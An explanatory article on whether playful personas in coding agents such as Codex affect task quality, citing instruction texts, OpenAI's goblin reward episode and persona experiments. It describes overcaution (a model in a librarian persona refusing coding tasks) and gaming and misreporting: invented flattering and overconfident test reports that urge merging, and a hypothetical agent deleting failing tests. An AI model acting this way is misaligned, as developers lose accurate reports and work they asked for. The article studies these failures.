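# Playful personalities in coding assistants and their effect on task performance

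## What a coding agent's personality is and where it comes from

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands over many steps to complete a software task. Developers and agents communicate in ordinary language, and an agent's manner may be curt, formal, chatty or joking. Some makers instruct or train their agents to be playful, which means joking, playing with words and treating the work lightly. Some developers add such instructions themselves. The effect of playfulness on the work matters because a developer may read an agent's messages for hours a day and has to decide from them what to accept and what to check.

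Researchers have rarely tested playful coding agents. Most relevant experiments are about related traits, such as warmth (signs of friendly intent and concern for the user), or about joking between coworkers. Codex is a useful first example because OpenAI has published much of its instruction text and described how one playful persona went wrong in training.

### What happens in a session

A session starts with a request, such as to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The agent's language model can only produce text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, uses that text to open files and run commands, then returns the results to the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who described the agent as the model plus the harness, and "surfaces" as the places where users interact with it. In this account the harness consists of both instructions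 and tools, so the text that sets the agent's personality is part of the harness.

In its instructions for an earlier model, GPT-5.1, OpenAI tells the agent to give a quick plan before its first action, explore the code, make its edits as patches and then test them, starting with the tests closest to the change (copy at Tech Dev Notes, *prompts/gpt_5_1_prompt.md*). Depending on the configuration, the agent must ask the developer to approve some commands. It should keep working until the task is finished and then report briefly. The developer therefore sees a good deal of conversation as well as code. A personality shows mainly in that conversation, though it can also appear in code comments and commit messages.

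### Three places a persona can come from

A persona is the character a model presents because someone instructed or trained it to. The traits that make up that character are its personality.

The maker can write the persona into the system prompt, which is standing text that sets the model's role, rules and manner and comes before the user's request. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison describes asking GPT-5 for the current date with a system prompt of his own, "speak french". GPT-5 gave the correct date in French. The language came from his instruction, and the date came from a hidden prompt that OpenAI had supplied.

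Users can also influence a coding agent's tone through standing instructions. Codex reads these from files named AGENTS.md, which developers usually use for coding conventions but which can also include a line about tone. Each file applies to its folder and everything below it, a file deeper in the tree overrides one higher up, and a direct request overrides both. The Codex app saves custom instructions from its settings to the user's personal AGENTS.md, so users can set a tone without opening the file. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in these files and advises developers to audit them. An instruction to joke that an older model partly ignored may therefore have more effect on a newer one.

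The third source is training, which fixes a model's habits before anyone prompts it. OpenAI's Ted Sanders, whom Willison quoted in October 2026, explained that models sharing a version number may resemble each other in "training data / personality". Habits formed in training are hard for users to remove with instructions. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) followed the word "load-bearing" through several versions of Anthropic's Claude. One user had counted it 0.5 times per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6 and 12 times in Opus 4.7. People kept reporting it in later models while they filled their instruction files with rules against it. Jadhav concedes that one person's count is weak evidence of a 24-fold rise, but the complaints were consistent.

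Jadhav also points out that some of the whimsy on the screen does not come from the model. While Claude Code works, the program shows a random word in the terminal, such as "Flibbertigibbeting", from a list of about 185 that a person wrote. Users can replace the list in the settings. Codex has optional animated pets that float over other windows and show whether the agent is running or waiting. A developer who calls an agent playful may mean any of these things, only some of which can affect the code.

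### Codex's settings and its personality passage

Codex users can choose Friendly, Pragmatic or None as the agent's personality, and according to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*, None disables the personality instructions. OpenAI's *Config basics* calls the choice a "communication style", which users can change mid-session with the command /personality. In *Codex CLI Personality System*, Vaughan (2026) sets it to none in his sample configuration for automated runs, where nobody is reading along to notice a friendly manner.

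In early 2026, OpenAI's code change *feat(core,tui,app-server) personality migration (#10307)* kept existing Codex users on Pragmatic by default, while new users got Friendly. When Codex started, it wrote Pragmatic into the settings if the user had not already chosen a personality and the machine had earlier sessions on it. Vaughan's guide of March 2026 shows the menu with Pragmatic selected. A sample configuration file that OpenAI had online in September still used Pragmatic as the example value, and noted that the setting applies to "supported models". Because the change sorted people by how long they had used Codex, a difference between the work of Friendly users and that of Pragmatic users could come from experience alone.

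The instructions for GPT-5.5, the model in Codex in April 2026, contain a slot that the harness fills with the passage for the chosen setting. The Friendly passage gives Codex "a vivid inner life" and describes it as "intelligent, playful, curious, and deeply present". It encourages Codex to offer "wry humor, a shared bit, or plain empathetic steadiness" as the moment requires, to move easily between serious reflection and "unguarded fun", and to make users feel that they are meeting "another subjectivity, not a mirror". The Pragmatic passage instead describes Codex as a "deeply pragmatic, effective software engineer" who values clarity and rigour, avoids cheerleading and artificial reassurance, and doesn't comment on the user's requests, positively or negatively, unless something needs escalating.

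The two passages differ in more than tone. Under Friendly, OpenAI also tells the agent to be proactive, to ask questions while the problem is still unclear and to name alternative paths. Under Pragmatic, it tells the agent to state its assumptions and point out weak arguments. Because these instructions affect what the agent does, a test that only switched between the settings could not show whether humour caused any difference. The agent still has a manner under None, because the GPT-5.5 instructions outside the slot call for engineering prose "with some life in it". The rules for the code, such as following the project's existing patterns and keeping edits narrow, stay the same under every setting.

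The wording has changed considerably in a short time. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.1 asked only for a tone that was "concise, direct, and friendly", and the most playful sample update was "Finished poking at the DB gateway." By August 2026 a third version was in circulation. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes a file that lets its own models run inside Codex. The instructions in DeepSeek's *Integrate with Codex* still begin by identifying the model as Codex and "based on GPT-5", which suggests that DeepSeek copied them from an OpenAI original. They describe "a curious, rich personality" and conversation like "a chat with an old friend", but don't use the words "playful" or "wry humor". The Friendly and Pragmatic passages are empty and the slot for them is gone, so choosing between the two would change nothing with this text. The GPT-6 models may not use the same wording. OpenAI does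 say that GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed, heavily formatted answers and may repeat certain phrases across sessions, and that developers should specify the style they want.

Psychologists commonly describe such differences between people using the Big Five model, which has five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (care and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress). The model grew out of statistical studies in which ratings of people on hundreds of adjectives clustered into about five groups. Researchers who give language models a personality often borrow these traits because questionnaires for them already exist. Playfulness is not one of the five. The Friendly passage would probably count as high in openness, extraversion and agreeableness, and the Pragmatic one as high in conscientiousness. An experiment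 with an "extraverted" agent is therefore only partly relevant to playfulness. A language model's trait score also summarises the text it produces under certain instructions, and may not predict how it goes about a task.

### The goblin episode

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a mistake that gives the clearest evidence of how a playful persona behaves in training.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, mentions of the creatures became much more common, typically as metaphors, and OpenAI found where they clustered.

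ChatGPT then offered a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and required the model to undercut pretension "through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

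The system prompt didn't mention goblins, so OpenAI looked for the cause in the training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problem without those words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had meant this reward to favour playful language, and creature metaphors happened to score well.

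That left the goblins in answers from people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The company's explanation is a loop. Rewarded playful answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and this made the tic more habitual still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

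OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, and employees who tried it in Codex noticed at once. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to the Codex text for GPT-5.5 that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins and the other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the ban appears twice. The same text also asks the agent to be playful. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who liked the goblin references.

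OpenAI investigated its own product with data that outsiders cannot inspect, and it did not report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the mentions of goblins would disappear. Its account of how they spread is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one. The investigation is one of the few in this field to examine playfulness itself, but OpenAI counted words and did not examine whether the code got better or worse. A reward for one optional persona altered the wording of a coding agent that never offered that persona. The model keeps what it learned in training even when a developer chooses None, which removes only the personality instructions.

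### Two users' opinions

Developers disagree about whether playfulness in coding agents is welcome. In *Claudes just want to have fun!*, a half-joking post on the discussion forum LessWrong, jonathanbreitg (2026) argues that people should be whimsical with their agents. According to the post, exchanges with an agent are usually dry, and developers come to dread each new message because it brings another decision to make on incomplete information. The post claims that joking makes the messages enjoyable to read, so the developer keeps working without feeling drained, and productivity rises "by a frankly embarrassing amount". The author does not think special instructions are needed, since models mirror the tone they receive. One commenter, who has agents act as cats, finds them far more pleasant over sessions of four hours or more and sees no significant loss of performance, but admits to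 "making stuff up". Another finds the friendly persona "unbearably twee".

According to the post, whimsy also makes the agent's obvious mistakes easier for developers to accept. The author does not consider whether developers who mind mistakes less also catch fewer of them.

The programmer Fabien Sanglard (2026), in *My agent.md to improve LLM-assisted code quality*, opens his instruction file by telling the agent to use as few words as possible in anything a human will read. He then bans superlatives and praise: "Give me the cold hard truth." He reports that the file considerably improved the code. However, most of the file consists of coding rules, such as using short function names, leaving no numbers unexplained, and writing a failing test before any bug fix. These rules could account for the whole improvement, and Sanglard did not try the file without its lines on tone. He adds that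 the agent follows the rules less closely as a session grows long, so he starts a new session for each feature or tells the agent to reload the file.

Both opinions rest on personal experience, without a comparison group or measurements. They also conflict less than they seem to, because Sanglard objects to wordiness and flattery, and an agent could make a short joke without either.

### Why a machine's manner might matter at all

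Research from the 1990s suggests that developers may not discount a coding assistant's jokes, even though they know the jokes come from software. In *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber reported experiments in which people applied social rules to ordinary desktop computers. In one experiment, participants took a lesson from a computer and then rated how well it had done. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used a different one, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied that they would be polite to a machine. In a later study, Nass and other colleagues varied only the wording of a computer's text, making it assertive or tentative. People recognised the two as different personalities and preferred the one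 that resembled their own.

These results concern simple programs and do not involve humour. They may also no longer hold. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment on desktop computers and did not find the effect, in results published in 2023. One interpretation is that people stop treating a technology socially once it becomes familiar. A coding agent that converses fluently gives far stronger social cues than a 1994 desktop program did, so the effect could well be larger with agents, but the old experiments cannot show whether it is.

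### Three senses of task performance

The LessWrong post and Sanglard's article both claim that the work improves, but one author gets more done in a day and the other gets better code. "Task performance" can mean at least three things, and a playful persona could affect each of them differently.

In the narrowest sense, task performance is the quality of the model's own output. A researcher gives the model the same tasks with and without the persona and compares the results, usually by running automated tests on the code. These experiments are cheap and easy to repeat because they don't involve users.

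Task performance in a broader sense is how long the developer and agent together take to finish a task, and how good the result is once the developer has corrected, rejected or accepted the agent's work. A persona can affect this by influencing the developer, even if it doesn't change the code the model writes. It may help a tired developer keep working, or it may take up time with banter. Measuring these effects requires human participants.

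The third sense is what remains in the finished software, including the faults that nobody noticed. If an agent introduces *F* faults and the developer catches a share *d* of them, *F* × (1 − *d*) remain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plain agent introduces 10 faults and the developer catches 80% of them, leaving two. If a playful agent writes equally good code but the developer reads its cheerful messages less critically and catches only 60%, four remain. A test of the model alone would show no difference between the two agents, and the developer might report a quicker and more pleasant afternoon, even though the number of remaining faults had doubled. If the jokes instead kept the developer reading closely and the developer caught 90%, one fault would remain. To find out which happens, researchers have to follow the code after the session ends, through the bugs people later report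 and the changes they have to undo.

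## Playfulness compared with warmth, flattery, confidence and working style

An agent's joking message may also be kind, compliment the developer or sound very confident. Any of these could change how closely the developer checks the code. A study that gives one group of developers a "fun" agent and another a dull one may therefore measure the effects of these other traits rather than of playfulness.

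### Definitions

Playfulness means joking, wordplay and treating the work lightly. It is close to the trait that *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) calls "humorous", which it defines as using jokes, puns or playful observations to entertain or ease tension. The paper defines the opposite as being straightforward, serious and literal, and a model with those traits can still be kind.

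Warmth can come with or without humour, and definitions of it can easily include more than friendliness and concern for the user. Zeng and colleagues define agreeableness as warmth, cooperation and a willingness to accommodate, which could include deferring to a user who is wrong. Their "gentle" trait, written with schoolteachers in mind, combines warmth with careful correction of errors, so a gentle coding agent would still tell a developer that the code is broken.

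Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy. Flattery is the part of sycophancy that consists of praise the work doesn't deserve. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a paper from November 2026, breaks sycophancy down into agreeing with dubious claims, flattering mediocre work, validating bad plans, mirroring the user's opinion and giving in to pressure. Its scale runs from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, so a model can also score as actively frank.

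Expressed confidence is how certain an agent sounds. It should match the evidence. An agent that has just run the tests can state the result flatly, but one guessing at the cause of a failure should say so. Zeng and colleagues describe their "assertive" trait as clear, decisive statements with little hedging, and note that such statements may be more certain than the facts allow.

Working style is what the agent does, such as when it asks, checks, warns or proceeds alone.

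### Four styles of humour

In 2003 the psychologist Rod Martin and colleagues published the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which distinguishes four ways people use humour in everyday life. Affiliative humour is friendly joking that makes others laugh and strengthens relationships. Self-enhancing humour helps a person stay cheerful under stress. Aggressive humour teases or mocks other people, and self-defeating humour makes them laugh at the speaker's expense. Psychologists generally regard the affiliative and self-enhancing styles as healthy and the other two as potentially harmful.

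A coding agent that has just broken a build could joke in any of these styles. It could say that the build has taken the afternoon off (affiliative), say that at least the error messages are getting more interesting (self-enhancing), ask whether the developer wrote the function for a bet (aggressive), or call itself an expensive way to delete semicolons (self-defeating). Teasing might discourage the developer from asking questions. Self-mockery might lead the developer to check the agent's work more carefully, or to stop using the agent. Nobody has established these effects for coding agents, but they are plausible enough that researchers testing "humour" should state which style they used. The "wry humor" and "shared bit" in Codex's Friendly passage are probably closest to the affiliative style.

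The questionnaire covers people's own habits, so it does not measure how a joke affects the listener. Its items also mix humour with other things. For example, people may agree with an item about putting themselves down to make friends or family laugh because they often put themselves down, whether or not they are funny. Ruch and Heintz (2017), in *Experimentally Manipulating Items Informs on the (Limited) Construct and Criterion Validity*, altered the items to test how much people's answers depended on the humour in them, and judged the questionnaire's validity to be limited.

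### How an agent sounds and how it works

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers of conversational products to define both a personality and a collaboration style. Personality "controls how the assistant sounds" and includes tone, warmth, directness, formality, humour, empathy and polish. Collaboration style controls how the assistant works: when it asks questions or makes assumptions, how proactive it is, when it checks its work and how it handles uncertainty or risk. Under this division, playfulness and warmth belong to personality. Sycophancy and overconfidence belong to both, because an agent that praises a bad plan is flattering in tone and also fails to warn the user.

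OpenAI's own examples do not keep personality separate from collaboration style. The guide's suggested template lists collaboration style under the heading "Personality". The sample "Personality" text for an expressive assistant combines being "playful when appropriate" with asking good questions when the problem is unclear, while the sample for a steadier assistant favours making progress over stopping to ask. A developer who swapped the steady text for the expressive one to get more humour might also get more questions.

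The Friendly passage in Codex, with its instructions on when to ask questions, has the same problem. The software package *lha 1.0.2* on docs.rs, which reuses the text under another name, shows that the same paragraph also tells the agent to become decisive once it has enough context, implement as it learns and stay "warm and upbeat". Elsewhere the passage gives the agent "tastes, preferences, and a point of view", which might make it less sycophantic. Instructions outside the passage offer some protection against a misleading report. When a developer requests a code review, the agent must put its findings first and mention gaps in the tests even if it found no faults. However, the instructions quoted by Gizmodo also require that the "Tone of your final answer must match your personality", so the personality affects the message in which the developer learns what went wrong.

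OpenAI has since become more specific about tone. Its *Using GPT-5.6* warns that labels such as "friendly" can be ambiguous and recommends describing the writing itself, for example by stating whether reassurance is appropriate. *Using GPT-6.2* no longer defines personality and collaboration style, but it still gives separate advice on writing style and on completing tasks.

### One failure report in five versions

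Suppose an agent has fixed a login page that rejected valid passwords. It runs the project's 40 tests, and 37 pass. Two password reset tests fail, and the agent does not know why. It skips one test because that test needs a mail server. The agent could report this in the following ways, all invented for this comparison.

| Version | Report |
|---|---|
| Plain | Valid passwords now work. Of 40 tests, 37 passed, two failed and one was skipped. Both failures are in password reset, and I haven't found the cause. The skipped test needs a mail server. Don't merge this yet. |
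| Playful | Valid passwords now work. Of 40 tests, 37 passed, two failed and one was skipped. Both failures are in password reset, which has forgotten how to help people who forget, and I haven't found the cause. The skipped test needs a mail server. Don't merge this yet. |
| Warm | I know this bug has been frustrating, and I'm sorry it isn't finished. Valid passwords now work. Of 40 tests, 37 passed, two failed and one was skipped. Both failures are in password reset, and I haven't found the cause. The skipped test needs a mail server. Please don't merge this yet. |
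| Flattering | You were right about the password check, and valid passwords now work. Of 40 tests, 37 passed, which is a credit to your design. Two password reset tests failed and one was skipped for lack of a mail server, but in code this good that's nothing to worry about. Go ahead and merge, as you planned. |
| Overconfident | Valid passwords now work. Of 40 tests, 37 passed, two failed and one was skipped. The failures in password reset have nothing to do with my change, and the skipped test will pass once there is a mail server. This is ready to merge. |

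All five versions give the correct test counts, so a researcher who checked only the numbers would find no difference. The playful and warm versions also keep the statement that the cause is unknown and the advice not to merge. They change only the tone and add some words. The flattering version leaves out that the cause is unknown and gives the quality of the developer's code as a reason not to worry. The overconfident version replaces the statement that the cause is unknown with a claim the agent has not verified. In both the flattering and overconfident versions, the agent advises the developer to merge.

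A reader needs the record of what the agent did, as well as the wording, to tell whether the last version is overconfident. If the agent had run the same two tests on the old code and they had failed there too, it would have had good grounds to say that its change was not responsible.

A playful report can also lose information if a joke replaces a fact. "Two tests are sulking and one slept in" is shorter than the plain version, but the developer can't tell whether the sulking tests failed or ran slowly, or whether the third was skipped or got stuck. Following OpenAI's advice for short answers from GPT-5.6 would prevent this, because the advice is to keep all required facts and caveats and cut generic reassurance first.

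A different working style would change the facts the agent has to report. An agent that set up a temporary mail server before reporting would have no skipped test to mention. One that deleted the two failing tests could truthfully report that no test had failed.

### Whether the traits move separately inside a model

A writer can change one trait without changing the others, but a model may have learned the traits together. Researchers have investigated this with persona vectors, a method from the 2025 Anthropic paper *Persona Vectors* by Runjin Chen and colleagues.

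As a model produces text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe how Chen and colleagues used them. The researchers wrote five pairs of system prompts for each trait, one prompt in each pair to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it, and put 20 questions to the model under every prompt. They then subtracted the average activations without the trait from the average with it:

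*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the persona vector *v* to the activations *h* at one layer while the model writes, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Another model then scores the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), but also studied humour and several other traits. When they fine-tuned models on flawed data, undesirable traits tended to rise together. To the researchers' surprise, humour tended to rise with them, while optimism tended to fall. They suspected that both overlapping vectors and the training data contributed. Training a model to be playful could therefore have side effects that instructing it to joke would not.

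Later results suggest that humour and sycophancy are distinct but rely on some of the same model components. Izawa and colleagues examined six traits, including these two, in two small models. In each model, three attention heads, components that pass information between words, contributed strongly to all six traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found that traits develop at different times during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The vector for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens (word fragments), whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. If humour were only a side effect of one general "personality" direction, it would probably have developed alongside evil.

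Zeng and colleagues tried to strengthen two traits at once in the model Qwen3-8B, using all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both weakened in 40. These results show which traits can coexist, but not whether strengthening humour alone makes a model more sycophantic. In their second model, gpt-oss-20b, the definition of playfulness made a large difference. Steering towards "creative/playful", meaning stories, games and silly examples, raised that trait's score by about 40 points, while steering towards "humorous" lowered the humour score by 27. The questions for the humour trait included "Tell me a joke", so the unsteered answers probably already scored high.

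Sycophancy has separable parts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Steering a model towards sycophantic agreement made it give in to users sooner but did not change how much it praised them. An agent could therefore stop complimenting developers and still accept their wrong diagnoses.

Warmth seems harder to separate from sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared 275 personas and found that the more agreeable ones were more sycophantic. Yet in most of the models, adopting a persona reduced sycophancy, so a warm persona is not necessarily worse than none. Preliminary work in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) instead linked sycophancy most closely to extraversion, but in models far smaller than those in coding agents. Neither paper isolates the effect of joking.

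Researchers cannot simply separate overlapping traits. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) removed the overlap between the Big Five directions, steering became much less effective. Steering results may also not apply to the instructions developers write. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently override steering vectors.

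### What a clean experiment must hold constant

To learn how developers react to playfulness, researchers can write playful and plain versions of the agent's messages in advance and attach both to the same faulty code. Any difference in how many faults the developers catch must then come from the messages. The two versions should match in facts, advice, length, kindness, praise and certainty, and the jokes should be of one stated style. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used a similar control for the Big Five personality traits, with 200 pairs of sentences per trait that matched in length, topic and sentence structure. Independent raters should confirm that the playful messages seem funnier but no warmer or more certain.

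To test whether joking changes the agent's own work, researchers have to use a live agent, because prewritten messages can't show this. They should run the agent on the same tasks with and without a playful passage, keeping the model version, tools, permissions and working-style instructions the same. The passage also makes the prompt longer, which may itself affect performance. OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests. The plain agent should therefore receive a neutral passage of equal length. The tasks should resemble the real work, since a general benchmark can miss serious damage. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed even when steering had made a model's writing incoherent.

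Researchers should also assign developers to agents at random, because people who choose a playful agent may differ in experience or in how carefully they check code. To study warmth as well, researchers need four agents: plain, playful, warm, and both playful and warm. If they compared only the plain agent with the one that has both traits, they could not tell which trait caused a difference, however many developers took part.

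## Does a persona change the quality of the model's own work?

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a joking persona makes a coding agent write better or worse code. Researchers have given models other personas, such as an engineer or a librarian, and tested the programs they wrote. They have also trained chat models to sound warm and checked their answers to factual questions. Although none of these experiments isolates the effect of humour, they give an idea of how much a persona can affect the quality of a model's output before anyone reviews it, and what kind of damage to look for.

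A persona described in the system prompt can change the code a model writes as well as the conversation around it, because a language model has no separate component for tone. It generates each word based on all the text before it, including the description of the persona. Training a model to adopt a style can have even wider effects, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

### Two engineers and a librarian

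*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested instructed personas on programming tasks. The researchers pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each received 12 tasks in Python or TypeScript. Each task involved restructuring a tangled module, fixing a bug or writing a program from a specification, and came with 8 to 11 automated tests. Each model answered every task five times under each of four system prompts, for a total of 480 completions.

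One of the four prompts was neutral. The other three each described a person in several paragraphs, without instructions on how to write code. Maya is an engineer who has worked on long-lived systems for about seven years and likes clear structure. Ron comes from small startups and distrusts abstraction. The researchers included Linnea, a research librarian, as a control. Her description is as long as the others but contains nothing about engineering.

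| Persona | Opus 4.8: average length (characters) | Opus 4.8: tests passed | GPT-5.5: average length (characters) | GPT-5.5: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,472 | 92.2% | 1,569 | 96.8% |
| Maya | 4,026 | 86.9% | 1,516 | 95.7% |
| Ron | 2,427 | 89.7% | 1,180 | 96.0% |
| Linnea | 2,794 | 67.1% | 1,429 | 94.5% |

The engineer personas mainly changed the length of the answers. Opus wrote 30% less as Ron and 16% more as Maya. It may have treated a line in Ron's description, that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', as an instruction to be brief. Neither persona improved Opus's code, which passed slightly fewer tests with each of them than with the neutral prompt. The drops were too small to establish harm, but the results also failed to meet the preset criterion for calling the prompts equivalent. An improvement would have been hard to detect because both models passed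 more than 90% of the tests without a persona.

The librarian had a much larger effect on Opus. In 55 of 60 responses, Opus said in character that it was not a software developer, and 12 responses contained no code. In one of these, it offered to find three books and a database tutorial instead. The librarian's description contains no instruction to refuse or avoid programming. GPT-5.5 received the same description and wrote the code without a disclaimer.

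Responses without code scored zero, so the other 48 Opus responses must have averaged about 84%. The missing programs therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the drop. The code Opus did write as Linnea also failed more tests than usual.

This result is less certain than its size suggests. Salomon and colleagues did not pre-register the counts of disclaimers and refusals, because they decided to count them only after noticing them. The five answers to each task are also not independent. When the researchers accounted for this, the effect of personas on correctness no longer differed to a statistically significant degree between the two models. The researchers published the full responses, so there is no doubt that the refusals occurred.

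For playful agents, the main lesson is that a persona whose identity isn't a programmer, such as a librarian, may give the model a reason to decline coding tasks. One of the LessWrong commenters has agents act as cats, which raises the same concern. The Friendly passage in Codex describes a temperament and doesn't change the agent's job, so it gives the model less reason to decline a task. Nobody seems to have tested whether this distinction matters. The experiment also asked for a complete program in a single response, whereas a coding agent can test its code and correct its own mistakes.

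### Descriptions of the developer

A system prompt may also describe the user. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told models that they were assisting a junior or senior developer who was a man, a woman or non-binary and came from Brazil, India or Spain. They compared each of the 18 resulting descriptions with a neutral prompt on 1,055 competition-style Python problems unrelated to the user. The study tests whether irrelevant personal text can disturb technical work, though it provides little evidence about the effects of an agent's own character.

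Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems with the neutral prompt and 66.0% on average with the descriptions, a decline of 1.54 percentage points. It did worse with all 18 descriptions, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, only the 3.6-point decline with the description of a junior, non-binary Indian developer was statistically significant. GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run, improved from 36.7% with the neutral prompt to 41.2% on average with the descriptions, and all 18 improvements were significant.

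GPT-OSS may have scored higher with the descriptions largely because it finished more answers, rather than because it programmed better. The model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, and the researchers had to exclude 3,928 outputs. They excluded 275 for the neutral prompt and between 177 and 228 for each description. The published percentages fit a total of 1,055 problems for every prompt, which suggests that missing outputs counted as failures. If so, GPT-OSS solved about 50% of the problems for which it produced a usable answer with the neutral prompt, and about 51% with the descriptions. This comparison is rough, because the missing problems were mostly hard ones and differed from prompt to prompt.

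Gemini also adapted its language to the supposed user. About two-thirds of its outputs included a culturally specific greeting such as "Hola", and about a third contained longer text in the developer's presumed language. Its code scored lower on a maintainability index, which estimates how easy a program is to understand and change. The average was 75.6 with the neutral prompt and 65.8 with the lowest-scoring description, a junior Spanish woman. Gupta and colleagues caution that text in another language can lower the index by adding lines to a program, even if the logic is no worse. A playful agent that puts banter in its code comments could misleadingly lower the index in the same way. On GPT-OSS, the descriptions made no significant difference to the index.

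### Personalities matched to the task

*Personality-Guided Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable result for personality in coding. The researchers asked GPT-4o what kind of programmer would best suit each programming task. GPT-4o answered with one of the 16 personality types in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator and a detailed description. The researchers then told a second model to write the code as that programmer.

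They tried this with seven models from 2023 and 2024 on four sets of short Python problems, running each combination of model and problem set three times. The share of problems solved rose in 23 of the 28 combinations. The largest gain was 12.9 percentage points, for GPT-4o mini on a set of beginners' problems called MBPP Sanitized.

The follow-up tests make it doubtful that personality caused the improvement. On the same problems, the model Qwen-Long solved 68.4% with a plain prompt and 80.8% with a personality written for each task. With a single personality type used for all tasks, it solved between 65.7% and 68.4%, and none of the 16 types beat the plain prompt. When ready-made descriptions of the types replaced the ones written for each task, it solved 65.5%.

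GPT-4o mostly chose between two types, INTJ and ISTJ. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, Qwen-Long solved about 71% of the problems as at least one of these types, so even a perfect choice between them would have fallen well short of 80.8%. More likely, GPT-4o's descriptions contained something useful about the task. In the published example, GPT-4o explains why an INTJ programmer would be good at writing the function and mentions algorithm design, breaking the problem into parts and thorough testing, so the coding model received advice based on another model's analysis of the problem.

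One result counts against this explanation. When the researchers passed on only the name of the type, not its description, Qwen-Long still solved 73.3%. This improvement over the plain prompt is less than half of the full gain. It is also unclear how far the gains carry over to better tests. MBPP+ repairs badly formed problems in the same set and adds many more tests. On it, six of the seven models gained between 0.8 and 3.7 points.

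A developer who adds a playful persona to an instruction file normally uses the same text for every task. This matches the fixed personalities in this study, which did not help.

### Why the coding results disagree

The effect of a persona depends on the model. Opus and GPT-5.5 received identical text about a librarian and behaved differently, probably because their makers trained them differently. Salomon and colleagues suggest that a persona acts as a mild instruction that competes with the model's tendency to help, and that Opus may give it more weight. This is an interpretation, since they did not examine the inside of either model. A persona that a developer finds harmless in one model may not be harmless in another.

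The results also depend on what the researchers used for comparison. Guo and colleagues measured the gains from their personality prompts against a prompt that already told the model to act as a programmer. The GPT-OSS baseline lost more answers than the other conditions, which made every description look better by comparison. Opus and GPT-5.5 solved nearly everything without a persona, so they had little room to improve. A persona also lengthens the prompt, and only the librarian experiment controlled for this by including a text of matching length without engineering content.

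The studies also used different tasks. A short function for beginners is harder to misunderstand than a request to restructure a module, and competition problems depend heavily on finding the right algorithm. None of the three studies gave the model an existing codebase to explore, where a persona might affect how many files it reads or whether it runs the tests.

Finally, language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so random variation can look like an effect when there are few runs. Gupta and colleagues ran each prompt once per problem. In the comparison with the largest decline, Gemini solved 78 problems only with the neutral prompt and 40 only with the description, so the outcome differed on 118 problems. If each of these outcomes were a coin toss, the difference between the two prompts would typically vary by about √118, or 11 problems, which is roughly one percentage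 point. The average decline of 1.54 points is not much larger.

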